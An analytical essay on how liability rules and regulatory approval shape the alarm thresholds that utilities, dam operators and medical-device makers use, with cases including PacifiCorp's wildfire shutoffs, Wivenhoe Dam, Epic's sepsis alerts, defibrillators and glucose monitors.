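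PacifiCorp's defense was a version of the cost-loss rule. *Jury finds PacifiCorp owes more than $73 million* (Haas and Profita, 2023) reports that the company's lawyers said it had to weigh the fire risk against the danger of cutting power to broad areas of the state. The strength of this argument depends on how large an area the company would have had to shut off. If an outage cost $500 per customer and a fire cost $1 billion, cutting off all of PacifiCorp's roughly 600,000 customers would cost $300 million and make sense only if the chance of a fire exceeded 30%. Cutting off 10,000 customers in the most exposed canyons would cost $5 million, which would lower the threshold to 0.5%.

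In June 2023 the jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent and reckless and held it responsible for damage from four fires. It awarded 17 plaintiffs more than $73 million, added $18 million in punitive damages, and allowed thousands of other property owners to claim later. According to legal commentary on JD Supra, PacifiCorp won on inverse condemnation, the claim that makes utilities strictly liable in California, so the verdict rested on fault.

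The verdict does not show what threshold a court would accept. The plaintiffs argued largely that nobody senior had been deciding whether to cut the power, which would mean the company had no threshold to defend. The calls about damaged lines also made the case easier to decide. Once equipment is failing in a windstorm, the chance of a fire is far higher than a forecast from the day before would have suggested, so keeping the power on could be careless under almost any threshold.

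Jurors also knew what had burned when they judged all of this. Michael Wara, a Stanford energy-policy expert, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *PacifiCorp verdict adds to pressure on utilities to speed up wildfire prevention* (2023) that juries in such cases live in or near the damaged communities and tend to sympathize with the victims. He expects a utility whose equipment started a fire to lose unless it can show it did everything in its power to prevent the fire. If he is right, the due threshold is well below C/L.

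### The disputed cause and the appeal

More than half of the property owners covered by the class action live in the Santiam Canyon. Lightning had started another fire nearby, the Beachie Creek Fire, weeks before the windstorm. PacifiCorp blames embers from that fire for the destruction in the canyon, and fire experts gave the jury conflicting accounts of the fire's path. In 2025 the Oregon Department of Forestry reported that it had found no evidence connecting PacifiCorp's equipment to the Santiam Canyon fire. The plaintiffs' lawyers accuse the department of ignoring key witnesses, including the federal firefighters who arrived first (Ehrlich, 2026, *PacifiCorp now owes over $1B in Oregon wildfires class-action lawsuit*).

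This dispute affects the shutoff decision as well as who should pay. Cutting power to a line prevents only the fires that the line would start. If embers would have burned the same houses anyway, a shutoff in the canyon would have prevented little of the loss, and the best threshold for a shutoff there would have been higher. But a utility has to estimate this in advance, and a fire already burning nearby is also a reason to shut off power more readily, because it occupies firefighters.

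Later juries decided how much individual owners should receive. In February 2026, one jury awarded $305 million to 16 people, which took the total past $1 billion. By the time the Oregon Supreme Court took up the case, 201 plaintiffs had won $1.25 billion, an average of about $6.2 million each. The awards include compensation for emotional distress.

On 8 April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals overturned the verdict and the awards in *James v. PacifiCorp*. The trial judge had told jurors they could assume that the evidence applied to everyone in the class. The appeals court ruled that this instruction was wrong because some of the evidence, especially about what caused each fire, concerned only particular fires, and some of the fires were more than 100 miles apart. This was one of PacifiCorp's 13 objections, and it decided nearly the whole appeal, so the court did not rule on whether the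 company should have cut the power.

At the Oregon Supreme Court's hearing on 3 November, many justices seemed to doubt that the instruction had confused anyone, since jurors had filled out a separate verdict form for each fire. On 20 November the court widened its review to every error PacifiCorp had raised on appeal. According to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026), these include whether the owners should have been able to sue as a group. Both sides must file further arguments in early 2027, and no more damages trials will take place in the meantime.

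*Berkshire-owned utility's wildfire lawsuits head to Oregon Supreme Court* (Stempel, 2026) reports that PacifiCorp has reached about $2.3 billion in settlements with people and businesses outside the class, and a $575 million agreement with the federal government. PacifiCorp also had to post court bonds while it appealed, which strained its cash flow, and it announced the sale of assets in Washington state for $1.9 billion, according to AP.

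PacifiCorp's shareholders will probably bear more of these costs than shareholders of a California utility would. Bob Jenks of the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, which represents customers, told Haas and Profita that the company could not reasonably charge customers for a verdict of gross negligence. Oregon's regulator would decide whether to allow the charge if the company requested it. If Jenks is right, PacifiCorp's b after such a verdict is close to 1 for any damages it can afford to pay, while its customers still bear most of the losses from an outage.

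### What utilities changed after their fires

PacifiCorp became more willing to cut power after 2020 and carried out its first large shutoff in Oregon in September 2022. It also hired more people to monitor the weather and expanded its network of weather stations in the state from about a dozen to more than 100. Better local forecasts let a utility shut off power to a smaller area, which reduces the cost of each shutoff.

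Xcel Energy began planned power shutoffs in Colorado after the Marshall Fire, which killed two people and destroyed more than 1,000 homes near Boulder in December 2021. Investigators concluded in June 2023 that an Xcel power line had probably started one of the two fires that merged. Xcel carried out the first shutoff in April 2024, when gusts of almost 100 mph were forecast, cutting power to about 55,000 customers.

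Hawaiian Electric had no program for planned shutoffs when fire destroyed Lahaina, on Maui, in August 2023 and killed about 100 people. Investigators later traced the fire to a broken line that the company had re-energized that morning. The company launched a shutoff program in July 2024. Its announced criteria combined drought, gusts above about 45 mph and relative humidity below about 45%. That humidity limit allows shutoffs in moister air than PG&E's 30% or SDG&E's 20%, but Hawaii's air is usually more humid, so the figures don't show which company is more cautious.

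The dates help to show which pressures could have caused each change:

| Utility | Destructive fire | First large shutoff or program | First major verdict or settlement | Role of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp, Oregon | September 2020 | September 2022 | June 2023 | A 2021 law required annual fire plans |
| Xcel, Colorado | December 2021 | April 2024 | September 2025 | Approved the shutoff plan in June 2025 |
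| Hawaiian Electric | August 2023 | July 2024 | August 2024 | Approved the 2025–2027 fire plan after the program began |

All three companies changed their practice before a court ordered them to pay or they reached a major settlement over the fire, but the expectation of paying could have influenced them. PacifiCorp's customers sued within weeks of the 2020 fires. Maui County sued Hawaiian Electric within weeks of the Lahaina fire, arguing that the company should have cut the power. Hawaiian Electric eventually agreed to pay $1.99 billion, and Xcel and two telecom companies agreed to pay $640 million over the Marshall Fire without admitting fault. Each utility had also just seen how much damage a fire near its own lines could do, and Xcel's equipment had started a huge fire in Texas weeks before its first Colorado shutoff.

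Regulators seem to have mattered most in Oregon, where the planning law came before PacifiCorp's first large shutoff. In Colorado and Hawaii, the companies acted first and regulators gave approval later. S&P Global's *New wildfire liability, mitigation laws in effect across Western US* (2025) reports that Colorado's regulator approved Xcel's shutoff plan as part of a $1.9 billion fire-prevention program whose costs the company can recover from customers. A regulator that lets a utility charge customers for new equipment and forecasting can make shutoffs more precise without requiring a specific threshold.

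Less evidence suggests that insurers drove the changes. Sharply higher premiums gave utilities a reason to reduce fires, but no published insurance policy appears to require a particular shutoff threshold. The incentive also weakens if customers pay the premiums. Idaho lets PacifiCorp recover its extra insurance costs through a separate charge on electricity bills, while Utah refused a similar charge and let the company recover only $11.6 million in premiums through its ordinary rates.

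PacifiCorp has also made its lines in Oregon more sensitive, much as PG&E did with its fast-trip settings. When the new settings cut the power, it stays off until someone has inspected the line. In June 2026, the settings caused seven outages around Madras, a farming area in central Oregon, affecting more than 2,800 customers. Residents complained at a town hall about spoiled food, lost business, stopped irrigation and medical devices without power. A company vice president answered, "We are going to err on the side of safety" (Styer Martínez, 2026, *Pacific Power holds heated town hall after frequent power outages*).

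These outages came two months after PacifiCorp won its appeal, so the victory did not lead it to give up the precaution. PacifiCorp still faced legal risk, since the Supreme Court could restore the verdict and, if it did not, the plaintiffs could try the case again. Governor Tina Kotek had also declared an emergency over extreme fire danger. After the complaints, PacifiCorp began adjusting the sensitivity and adding equipment that restores power faster. Customers can thus press a utility to reduce false alarms without suing, though complaints at a crowded town hall put less pressure on it than having to compensate them would.

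### Safe harbors for utilities with an approved plan

Several western states have reduced utilities' liability since 2024. *Laws and Legislation for Wildfire Mitigation Plans* (2025), a survey by the US national laboratory PNNL, lists Arizona, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming as applying a modified liability standard to utilities with an approved wildfire plan. Idaho and Montana use a rebuttable presumption. The summaries of the Wyoming and Utah laws here come from CSG West, an association of western state legislatures.

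| State | What the utility has to do | Protection in a lawsuit over a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reasonably carry out its approved plan with respect to the cause of the fire | The court presumes that it was not negligent |
| Montana | Substantially follow its approved plan at the place where the fire started | The court presumes that it acted reasonably, and there are no punitive damages |
| Wyoming | Comply with its approved plan | Victims recover economic losses if they prove noncompliance or gross negligence |
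| Utah | Comply with its approved plan | The law caps damages |
| Arizona | Have an approved plan | A modified liability standard applies |

A presumption that a utility was careful has a limited effect, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It may matter most to juries, which will hear that the law presumes the utility acted reasonably, and to judges deciding whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Wyoming's law, as CSG West summarizes it, goes further because a utility that complied with its plan would not be liable for ordinary carelessness.

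Montana's law also has provisions stronger than its presumption. The Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated* (2025) bars courts from holding a utility strictly liable for a wildfire, and it limits emotional distress damages to cases where the victim suffered bodily injury or someone died. An uninjured homeowner in Montana could not win the distress damages that formed part of the Oregon awards, even after proving negligence. These limits reduce b whether or not the utility followed its plan.

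#### Does the plan need a threshold?

Neither Idaho nor Montana requires a plan to state a numerical threshold, such as a probability or wind speed, at which the utility will cut power. Idaho's *Wildfire Standard of Care Act* requires procedures for shutoffs only "if considered appropriate by the electric corporation". Under the guidelines in the Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 36774* (2025), a utility that plans to use shutoffs should summarize the conditions for them and its decision criteria. Montana's plans must describe a shutoff strategy that balances fire risk against the community's need for electricity, and must consider effects on first responders, health services and communications.

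Plans can therefore be vague. The *Wildfire Mitigation Plan* page of NorthWestern Energy, Montana's largest utility, describes shutoffs as a last resort for times when the risk of keeping lines on is "unacceptably high". Idaho Power's Fire Potential Index rates each day green, yellow or red by how likely a large fire is to develop and spread. The company uses the index to prepare, but a red rating does not automatically lead to a shutoff. A smaller Idaho utility's plan uses modeled fire severity only to guide "potential" consideration of a shutoff, according to the Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 37120* (2026).

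In the safe harbor model, the plan has a clear limit and a protected utility follows it exactly. A plan without a number might let the utility claim protection whether it cuts the power or leaves it on. A utility has a reason to prefer such a plan, because a stated threshold of 2% would make a violation easy to prove if a fire started at a forecast of 3%. Idaho's utilities similarly said that monthly progress targets could create a false impression that they were not complying with their plans. If vague plans protect utilities, b falls while the company still chooses its own threshold, so a safe harbor could lead to more missed fires even if no regulator approved a higher threshold.

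#### Who checks the plan?

Idaho's Public Utilities Commission has six months to approve or reject a plan. The commission must consider the plan's cost and how well it reduces the fire risk, and consult the state forester, local governments and fire districts. The utility must update the plan every year and report whether it has complied.

The commission's review of Idaho Power's plan, which it approved in April 2026, shows how thorough these checks are. The company told the regulator that it could not precisely estimate the cost of future fires, because the cost depended too much on the weather, the terrain, the population and the outcome of lawsuits. Without an estimate of L, nobody can calculate C/L. The regulator's staff found the shutoff procedures reasonable and consistent with industry practice. The Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Order No. 37004* (2026) records that they also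 asked for improvements in later plans, including figures on how well the fire models had performed, data on the condition of equipment in the estimates of ignition risk, and a way to count possible deaths.

The staff also recommended standard practices for testing Idaho Power's in-house fire-risk forecasting software and tracking its versions and faults. But the company can already claim the presumption under the plan in force. Approval therefore does not show that the forecasts are calibrated, and a court that presumes the utility was careful may be relying on a model whose accuracy the utility has not demonstrated to the regulator.

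In Montana, the Public Service Commission approves the plans of regulated utilities, city councils approve those of municipal utilities, and a cooperative's own board of trustees approves the cooperative's plan. The board has to hold a public meeting and accept comments, and its members answer to the customers who elect them. Those customers bear the outages and would also pay for a large judgment, so the board has some reason to weigh both. But the board is also deciding how much legal protection the cooperative will get.

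Idaho's utilities warned the commission that the safe harbor could discourage better methods, because unless they could amend their plans during the year, they might have to follow outdated ones strictly to keep their protection. The economic model predicts this problem when approval covers a particular forecasting system. The commission agreed to consider amendments at any time, but approval can take as long as six months, and an amendment does not protect a utility against claims from earlier fires. A utility that finds a flaw in its forecasting model in June could therefore have to keep using the approved method for the whole fire season or risk losing its protection by switching to a better one.

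#### Can a plaintiff argue that the threshold was too high?

Suppose an Idaho utility's approved plan calls for a shutoff when the chance of fire reaches 3%, but the best threshold was 1%. One night the forecast chance is 2%, the utility leaves the power on, and a fire starts in a canyon. Because the utility followed its plan, the court presumes it was not negligent. The owner of a burned house could try to overcome the presumption with an expert who testifies that 3% was far too high for that canyon.

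The utility would answer that the regulator had already decided the question by approving the plan. Under another section of the Idaho Legislature's *Wildfire Standard of Care Act* (2025), an approved plan "shall establish the electric corporation's duty to its members and the public". If the plan defines the whole duty, a utility that follows it cannot be negligent. The plaintiff could then dispute only whether the utility followed the plan, and the presumption would be almost impossible to overcome.

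The law's history supports the plaintiff. According to the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a group that campaigns for limited government, an earlier bill would have made a utility responsible only if it failed to comply substantially with an essential element of its plan. That bill failed, and legislators instead passed one with a rebuttable presumption, which suggests that they wanted to allow some claims against utilities that had followed their plans. No Idaho court appears to have decided the question yet.

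Montana's law is clearer. Other evidence may rebut the presumption, and the test is whether the company showed the care expected of a reasonable, similarly situated utility in the state at the time. A plaintiff can therefore argue that a reasonable utility would have used a lower threshold. But this could be hard to prove if Montana's few large utilities all adopt the same high threshold, because each can cite the others as evidence of reasonable practice.

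Like a damage cap, a presumption can improve or worsen the threshold, depending on who bears the cost of shutoffs. Suppose a utility that leaves a line on would lose half of the lawsuits over any resulting fires, and the presumption reduces this to a fifth of them, so b falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If C/L is 1% and the utility bears a tenth of the shutoff cost, its threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is closer to the best level. If it bears the whole shutoff cost, its threshold rises from 2% to 5%, which is further from the best level.

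The two states treat outages differently. Montana applies the same negligence test to harm from carrying out a plan, but the presumption in the utility's favor covers only claims for wildfire damage. Someone whose medical equipment failed in a badly managed shutoff could therefore sue without overcoming that presumption. The law lists property damage, injury and death as recoverable damages, so a shopkeeper probably could not recover lost trade.

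The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 61-1808* (2026) makes the lawsuits described in the presumption section the only civil remedy for harm related to an approved plan, and that section is about wildfire damage. A court could read this as barring any claim by Idaho customers over planned shutoffs. New Mexico legislators considered a bill in 2026 that would have explicitly shielded these shutoffs. Such a law reduces both a and b, so the threshold could move either way.

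#### Have the laws changed how often utilities cut the power?

No published study appears to have measured the effect of these laws. Idaho's law took effect in July 2025, but the commission approved Idaho Power's plan only in April 2026 and was still issuing orders on other utilities' plans in June and July. Most of these companies have had at most one fire season with an approved plan, and one season's weather can easily hide a law's effect.

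The fact that a utility has a shutoff program is not evidence that the safe harbor had an effect either. PacifiCorp started its Idaho program in 2023, two years before the safe harbor, according to T&D World's *Idaho Public Utilities Commission Acknowledges Eastern Idaho's Utility Wildfire Mitigation Plan*. Companies may also have listed shutoffs in their plans because regulators expected them to.

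PacifiCorp could provide a useful test because it operates under different rules in neighboring states. In 2025, Oregon rejected a bill that would have presumed that a utility with an approved plan was acting reasonably. Oregon still requires plans, and in 2026 its Public Utility Commission approved three utilities' plans that treat shutoffs as a last resort. Researchers could compare PacifiCorp's decisions in Oregon and Idaho on days with similar forecasts, before and after Idaho's law. If Idaho's safe harbor raises the threshold for cutting power, shutoffs there should become less common than in Oregon for the same fire risk. PacifiCorp would have to release its forecasts both for days when it cut power and for days when it didn't.

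More states may adopt such laws before anyone has done this. *Wildfire Lawsuits Against Utilities Fuel a Debate Over Who Should Pay* (Dickie, 2026) reports that western states, including California, are considering further protections for utilities.

### Wivenhoe Dam and its approved manual

A long lawsuit in Australia tested how much an approved manual protects people who follow it or claim to have followed it. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011, days of heavy rain nearly filled the space reserved for floodwater. The dam's engineers had to release a lot of water quickly, and the river flooded thousands of homes and businesses in Brisbane and Ipswich.

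The engineers had faced a choice much like deciding whether to shut off power. Releasing more water early would have left more room for the coming rain, but it would have flooded rural bridges and cut off the people who relied on them. If the rain had fallen elsewhere, the early release would have been a false alarm. Waiting kept the bridges open longer but risked a much larger release later.

The dam had a flood manual that the Queensland government had approved, and unlike the American fire plans, it contained numerical thresholds. As long as the engineers expected the lake to stay below 68.5 meters, their main aim was to limit disruption to rural areas downstream. Above that level, protecting the city came first, and above 74 meters the priority was to save the dam itself. The engineers had to predict lake levels using the best available forecasts of rainfall and river flow, but the manual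 gave no probability at which they should treat a level as likely.

In practice, the engineers based their releases mainly on rain that had already fallen. More than 6,500 people and businesses brought a class action against the state of Queensland; Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam; and SunWater, which helped manage floods there. They argued that the manual required the engineers to act on forecasts as well, and that larger, earlier releases would have reduced the flooding. The defendants replied that rainfall forecasts were too unreliable to justify flooding people downstream.

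In *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a judge of the New South Wales Supreme Court sided with the flood victims. He found that the manual required the engineers to consider forecasts when choosing a strategy, and that they had been negligent not to do so. He later assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state.

A Queensland statute protected dam owners who followed an approved flood manual, but only for what they did honestly and without negligence. The defendants relied on it, and the judge rejected the defense. The statute's terms made the protection weak because they excluded the people who most need a safe harbor, those whom a court would otherwise find negligent. Idaho's presumption at least helps a utility before the court has decided whether it was careless.

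Seqwater appealed and won in 2021. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that departing from the manual did not by itself prove negligence. Under Queensland law, the standard for professionals is what respected practitioners in their field widely accept as competent. The court found that the victims had not shown the engineers fell short of that standard. In 2022, the High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal.

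The two judgments would give an operator different reasons to use a forecast. Under the first, engineers risk liability for flood damage if they ignore a forecast that their manual requires them to use. Under the second, they may avoid liability as long as their profession commonly relies on rain that has already fallen, even if forecasts have become good enough to prevent losses. Professional custom can thus protect engineers who keep using an old method when a better model exists, which gives an individual operator little reason to be the first to change.

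SunWater and the state had agreed to pay A$440 million before the appeal court ruled. Seqwater ended up paying no damages for the same engineers' decisions.

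## Medical alarms and the thresholds regulators approve

A state can approve a utility's fire plan without knowing how often the forecasts behind it are wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually asks for a medical alarm's error rates before a company can sell it. FDA approval can also stop an injured patient from suing the maker over the design, but only if the device went through the agency's strictest review.

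### How a device gets its threshold

The maker proposes the operating point. It tests the device on patients whose condition is known from a more accurate test, calculates the rates of misses and false alarms, and submits the results for the setting it wants to sell. Sensitivity is the medical term for the hit rate, and specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom the device raises no alarm. The FDA decides whether these rates are good enough for the intended use, but it does not publish a C/L from which a threshold could be calculated.

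IDx-DR is an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Before the trial, its maker had to commit to targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The system reached 87% and 91%, and the FDA authorized it in 2018.

Whether the buyer can change the threshold after the sale depends on the device. A hospital can adjust the limits on a bedside heart monitor, but an airport cannot adjust the defibrillator on its wall. The maker usually needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety, which can include moving a threshold.

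A predetermined change control plan lets the maker update its AI software without a new application for each change the plan covers, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA authorizes the planned changes as part of the original application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

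The FDA first described the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, which used an intensive-care alarm as an example. The maker could update the model to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stayed the same or rose. This condition treats the two errors unequally, because the maker may not accept a few more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, even if patients would be better off overall.

### Software outside device review

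Congress exempted some software from device rules in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. To qualify, software must also let doctors and nurses review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Its examples of devices included software that searches patient data for signs of sepsis or stroke and alerts staff. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

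The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which is somewhat more permissive. For example, if only one option is medically appropriate, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software recommends a single option. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

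JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight. A sepsis alarm is supposed to make staff act quickly, so its exemption is open to question. Hospitals nevertheless adopted the most widely used sepsis alarm, from the medical records company Epic Systems, without FDA clearance. The FDA authorized a competing tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024.

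The exemption also makes it easier to argue that the clinician was responsible for a miss, because a maker has to leave the decision to the clinician to stay outside device review.

### When approval protects the maker

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a procedure. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that Riegel could not sue over the design. Federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the FDA's for devices approved this way, and the court held that a verdict against the design would impose such a requirement.

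Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the cost of a more dangerous design, but the patients who benefited from it "are not represented in court". His reasoning applies well to alarms. If a maker raises an alarm's threshold, a person whose emergency it then misses can testify, while the people spared needless treatment will never know that the change helped them.

Premarket approval therefore works like a full safe harbor for the approved threshold. The maker also needs the FDA's permission to change the design in ways that affect safety. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for instance by selling a batch that did not match the approved design.

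Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed in 1990. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to older devices. This review, called 510(k) clearance, took about 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her suit to proceed because showing that a device resembles an older one does not show that either is safe.

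Well over 90% of the AI devices on the FDA's public list entered the market through 510(k) clearance, and only a handful have premarket approval. Most makers of AI devices can therefore be sued over their thresholds. They can argue that the FDA's clearance shows the design was reasonable, but some judges do not let juries hear about the clearance.

Comparing a new device with an older one may itself favor low thresholds. Suppose an older alarm catches 95% of emergencies and a new one catches 93% with half the false alarms. The new alarm might be better for patients, but its maker has to explain why a device that misses more emergencies is as safe as the old one. Matching the older device's sensitivity is easier. This is an inference from how the review works, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

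A device with no older equivalent can go through a third route, De Novo classification. The FDA then writes specific rules for that device and its successors, and these rules can block some claims. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a tampon label should have warned of toxic shock differently, because the FDA had prescribed the warning. A suit demanding different error figures on an alarm's label could fail for the same reason, though a suit over the threshold itself would have a better chance.

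Software that regulators do not review as a medical device does not get this protection, because the law that blocked Riegel's suit covers only devices. Its makers may have another defense, since American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic's sepsis model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and issues an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

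University of Michigan researchers published an influential independent test of the first version in 2021. They set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. NHLBI, a US government research institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The model flagged sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of the 2,552 cases.

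Epic disputed the results, and part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled results for the first model from 922,754 patient records and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

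Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, the study found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one. The table also includes results for Tufts Medicine, from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), and for Mass General Brigham, from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Most of the shares of patients flagged are calculated from the published rates.

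| Health system | Version | Threshold score | Sepsis cases caught | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 6 | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Michigan, 2024–2025 | Second | 14 | 60% | 19% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Second | 29 | 60% | 15% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | Second | 37 | 60% | 8% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | Second | 35 | 60% | 5% | 20% |
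| Tufts, Massachusetts | Second | 25 | 62% | 14% | 15% |
| Mass General Brigham, Massachusetts | Second | 9 | 82% | 21% | 11% |

The second version is better. At Michigan it caught almost twice the share of sepsis cases while flagging about the same share of patients, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a single national default would be wrong for many hospitals. Epic suggests starting with 25 and leaves the final choice to each health system.

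The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The ratio of false to true alarms depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. At Tufts, the sepsis alarm wrongly flagged six patients for every one it flagged correctly. But staff see individual alerts, and when Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

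Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alert often silenced a later correct one. Hospitals that mute alerts may therefore miss more cases even if the threshold stays the same.

Whether an alarm missed a case also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the Mass General Brigham data, 2.9% of patients had sepsis by the definition Epic used to train the model, but only 1.2% did by the definition used in the hospital quality reports of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. A court would have to choose a definition before deciding whether an alarm had failed.

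Even 24 false alerts for every true one could be acceptable if nobody else had noticed that the patient was sick. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, finding one case takes about two hours. The alert is much less useful if the doctors already suspect sepsis. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

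### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) decides whether to shock someone who has collapsed. It should shock ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, but not a normal heartbeat or a heart with no electrical activity, which a shock cannot restart. Bystanders use AEDs without training and have to trust the device's decision.

The American Heart Association recommended limits for both kinds of error in 1997:

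| Heart rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ventricular fibrillation | Shock | More than 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia, another dangerous rhythm | Shock | More than 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | More than 99% |
| No electrical activity | No shock | More than 95% |
| Other rhythms that do not need a shock | No shock | More than 95% |

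The limits are strictest for needless shocks to a normally beating heart, the most harmful kind, because they can cause fibrillation. The limits allow up to ten times as many errors when the patient is in fibrillation. An AED checks the rhythm again every couple of minutes, so it may catch fibrillation it missed, although each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival. The international standard for defibrillators also requires more than 90% sensitivity for fibrillation and more than 95% specificity.

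These limits follow the logic of the cost-loss rule, although the association did not calculate C/L. Most other alarms disturb someone other than the patient they protect. When an AED fails to give a needed shock or gives a needless one, the same patient suffers and could blame the maker, so the maker has less reason to favor one kind of error.

AED makers now have more legal protection than the makers of most AI devices. The FDA received about 72,000 reports of AED failures between 2005 and 2014, many of them involving faulty parts, and in 2015 it began to require premarket approval. Under *Riegel*, patients generally cannot sue over the approved shock threshold, but they may still sue over an AED that the maker built incorrectly. A federal law from 2000 also protects most bystanders who use an AED in an emergency. The limits on errors are older than the premarket approval requirement, so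 the protection under *Riegel* cannot explain them.

### Glucose monitors and insulin pumps

A continuous glucose monitor measures sugar levels under the skin and sends a reading to a phone every few minutes. Very low blood sugar can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, and it often happens during sleep. The user guide for the G7 15 Day monitor from Dexcom (2025) describes two main alarms for low glucose. Users can set the ordinary one anywhere from 60 to 150 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) or turn it off. The other, called Urgent Low, is fixed at 55 mg/dL. Users cannot turn it off, but they can silence all alerts on the phone for up to six hours.

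Dexcom tested the monitor on 130 adults in clinics, where staff deliberately raised and lowered many participants' glucose:

| Alarm level | Alarms that were false | Low-glucose events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mg/dL | 53.0% | 17.4% |
| 60 mg/dL | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 70 mg/dL | 17.7% | 7.9% |
| 80 mg/dL | 12.9% | 3.8% |

A higher level seems to reduce both kinds of error only because each row defines danger differently. An alarm at 70 counts as correct if glucose is at 70 or below, even if it never approaches 55. Most false alarms at 55 were near misses, since glucose was below 70 in 88% of all cases where that alarm sounded. Someone who sets the ordinary alarm at 70 will usually get a warning before glucose falls to 55.

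The FDA's rules for these monitors come from a De Novo classification. *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets minimum accuracy for different glucose ranges. In the clinical study, the monitor must never read below 70 when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when it is below 70. The label must state the rates of false and missed alerts, but the rules set no maximum for either and do not require an alarm that users cannot turn off. Dexcom may have chosen the fixed alarm itself, or the FDA may have asked for it during the review.

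Recent recalls and lawsuits involve both kinds of error. In 2025 Dexcom recalled more than 700,000 receivers because faulty speakers could leave users unaware of an alarm. Levine's *Abbott FreeStyle Libre 2 Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a Louisiana woman is suing Abbott, claiming that her sensor showed normal readings while her glucose rose to about 700 mg/dL and caused a dangerous complication. No court has ruled on her claim. Law360's *DexCom Says Diabetes Tech Issue Isn't Investor Fraud* reports that investors have sued Dexcom over its monitor's reliability and that the company has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit.

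False warnings can be just as dangerous. Abbott announced in November 2025 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give false low glucose readings, which may lead people to eat sugar or skip insulin they need. The company had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected to the problem.

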